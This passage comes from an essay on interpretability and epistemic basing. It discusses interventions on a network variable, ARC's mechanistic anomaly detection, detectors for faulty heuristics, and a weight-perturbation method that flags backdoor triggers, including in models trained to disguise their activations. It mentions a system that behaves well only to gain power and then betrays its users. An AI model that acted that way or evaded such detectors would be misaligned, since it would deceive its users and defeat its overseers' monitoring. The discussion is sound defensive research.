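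A defender of interventions can reasonably reply that every swap has a particular base input, so the experimenter can use the transcript in question as the base. If she copies $J = 0$ into that run and the answer becomes "no", then this particular "yes" depended on $J$. She can also repeat the run from exactly the same starting state, which nobody can do with a juror. If the transcript also contains footage, she has to remove it before swapping $J$, as with the confession in Mansour's case.

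This requires a separate test for each answer, whereas ARC wants a general method. Suppose the experimenter can divide the "yes" answers on trusted transcripts by cause: 60% come from testimony, 39.2% from footage, 0.5% from official language and 0.3% from parking receipts. She doesn't know which causes are bad, but she is confident that the bad ones account for less than 1% of the answers. ARC proposes considering every set of causes that explains at least 99% of the answers, and trusting a new answer only if all of these sets explain it. Every such set includes testimony and footage, so answers with those causes pass. Some sets leave out official language or parking receipts, so the method flags answers with either cause, even though a parking receipt may be good evidence.

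ARC suggests that causal scrubbing might supply the explanations this method needs, though its own work uses a different approach. ARC has not solved how to find these explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director expects finding them to be the main bottleneck, and gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it.

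*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC employee, argues that the idea of a "usual reason" is too vague. Suppose a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI system guarding the diamond defeats them with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but it is unclear whether it is safe for the usual reason. The post is pessimistic about finding a definition that flags tampered cameras without also flagging the nanobot defense. It adds that a system that behaves well only to gain power would arguably still be acting for its usual reason when it betrayed its users.

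Some methods already judge single outputs without any explanation. Johnston and colleagues fitted anomaly detectors to their models' activations on easy questions with Alice-like names, then used them to try to detect the faulty heuristic on harder questions with new names. With one of the better detectors, a random answer from the heuristic looked more anomalous than a random normal answer 79% of the time in Llama and 94% in Mistral. The figures were about the same, 81% and 93%, on questions where the heuristic and the correct method gave the same answer, so the detector was picking up a difference that the answers did not show.

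It is less clear that the detector was detecting the heuristic. The models had learned to treat two groups of names differently, so the activations may only have recorded which group a name belonged to. The detector also used unlabelled examples from the test set. On Llama's tasks other than arithmetic, average scores were all below 80%, and many were close to chance. No detector worked well on every model and task.

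Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look at the weights instead. They change the weights slightly many times and record how the network's loss changes on a new input $x$ and on trusted examples $z_1, \ldots, z_n$. Their basic score is the average correlation,

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big),$$

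where $\hat{y}$ is the network's own answer to $x$. If the same mechanism handles the new input and the trusted ones, disturbing that mechanism should affect them together. A low score suggests that something else produced the answer.

They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. In language models, the method ranked triggered inputs as more anomalous than normal ones at least 98% of the time for every type of backdoor, including in models trained to disguise their activations. Their explanation is that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour unchanged, so it relies on changes to the weights that barely affect the trusted examples. But a stray intermediate that helps produce *every* ordinary answer would affect the trusted examples too, so it would look normal.

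All these methods compare an answer with trusted answers, and a network's normal reason may not be a good one. If a network relied on official language throughout the trusted examples, its first sensible use of a parking receipt would be an anomaly. Anomaly detection can help show that a network handled this transcript the same way as the ones in the experiment, but the experiment still has to show that it handled those well.

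### Should researchers study behaviour instead?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that looking inside models is the right place to start. They argue that current internal methods are "too fragile" to show whether a model has beliefs, desires or intentions, because these methods take too little account of how the model behaves in different settings.

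Their best example uses Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and *acceptance*. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A juror may accept that the defendant is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, while suspecting that he did it. Acceptance varies with the stakes, which should not affect belief. A probe that finds a "true" label in the activations might be detecting either belief or acceptance. To tell which, we have to change the stakes and see whether the label changes.

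The worry applies to $J$ as well. $J$ might represent what the testimony establishes, or only what is good enough to say in a low-stakes exercise. To test this, the experimenter could tell the model that its answer will send someone to prison. If $J$ changes while the evidence stays the same, $J$ was probably closer to acceptance.

Friedman and Duede compare interpretability to neuroscience, where John Krakauer and others have argued that nobody would discover flight by studying a single feather. They recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history, and using *severe tests*, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They don't reject mechanistic work, but they think it provides only part of the explanation, and not the largest part.

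A defender of interventions can answer that the critics' examples mostly concern probes and circuit tracing. Probes only find information, whereas a swap tests whether the network uses it. More importantly, behaviour doesn't always show why a model did something. One study the critics praise found that models changed their stated views, and their choice between single-use and reusable utensils, after reading or debating about the topic. This shows that the reading or debate had an effect, but not whether the evidence or the tone persuaded the model.

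But more behavioural tests often help with that, as the defender should concede. One such test, rewriting the transcripts in alarming language, exposed the tone feature that the swaps had missed. Swaps severely test $J \vee F$ against the rival algorithm that never computes $J$, but if official language always accompanies good testimony, they don't test it against an algorithm that responds to that language instead.

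The two sides are also closer than they first seem. Like Friedman and Duede, Geiger and colleagues judge explanations by how well they predict behaviour in new circumstances. But Friedman and Duede can't use behaviour alone to tell apart two networks that behave alike in every case anyone has checked, and swaps are most useful for this.

### What the accounts of basing would say

This case would satisfy McCain's account, at least relative to the variables the experimenter listed. On this transcript, changing $J$ while the footage stays fixed changes the answer, no other listed variable comes between $J$ and the answer, and good testimony is enough for a "yes". Strictly, the direct cause is $J$ rather than the witness's report, and McCain would treat the report like an earlier premise in a chain of inferences.

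The result is also strong evidence of basing, on Wedgwood's account. The report affects the answer only when the witness is reliable, which is when it supports the answer, as we would expect if the report had its effect *in virtue of* supporting the answer. The rule still needs a separate defence. On Armstrong's and Turri's accounts, success on new transcripts is evidence that the network has the right disposition. The checks for stray intermediates make it less likely that the answer merely accords with that disposition, as the vase's shattering accorded with its fragility.

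On Ye's account, the result is evidence of basing in the step from the report to $J$ if $R$ counts as a belief about support. The result does not bear on the purest doxastic accounts, because the state they require need not have any effect that a swap could reveal.

The swaps also don't answer Jewell's question of what a part of the network is for. For that, the experimenter would do better to look at training than to run more swaps. If she controls the training data, she can include many transcripts with official language but no good testimony, and many with good testimony but no official language. A network that relied on official language would get these wrong, and training would tend to change it. If $J$ survived that training because it tracked good testimony, it would be much more plausible that tracking good testimony is its function. This would also help settle what $J$ represents,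 since Millière and Buckner look for the answer in the same training history.
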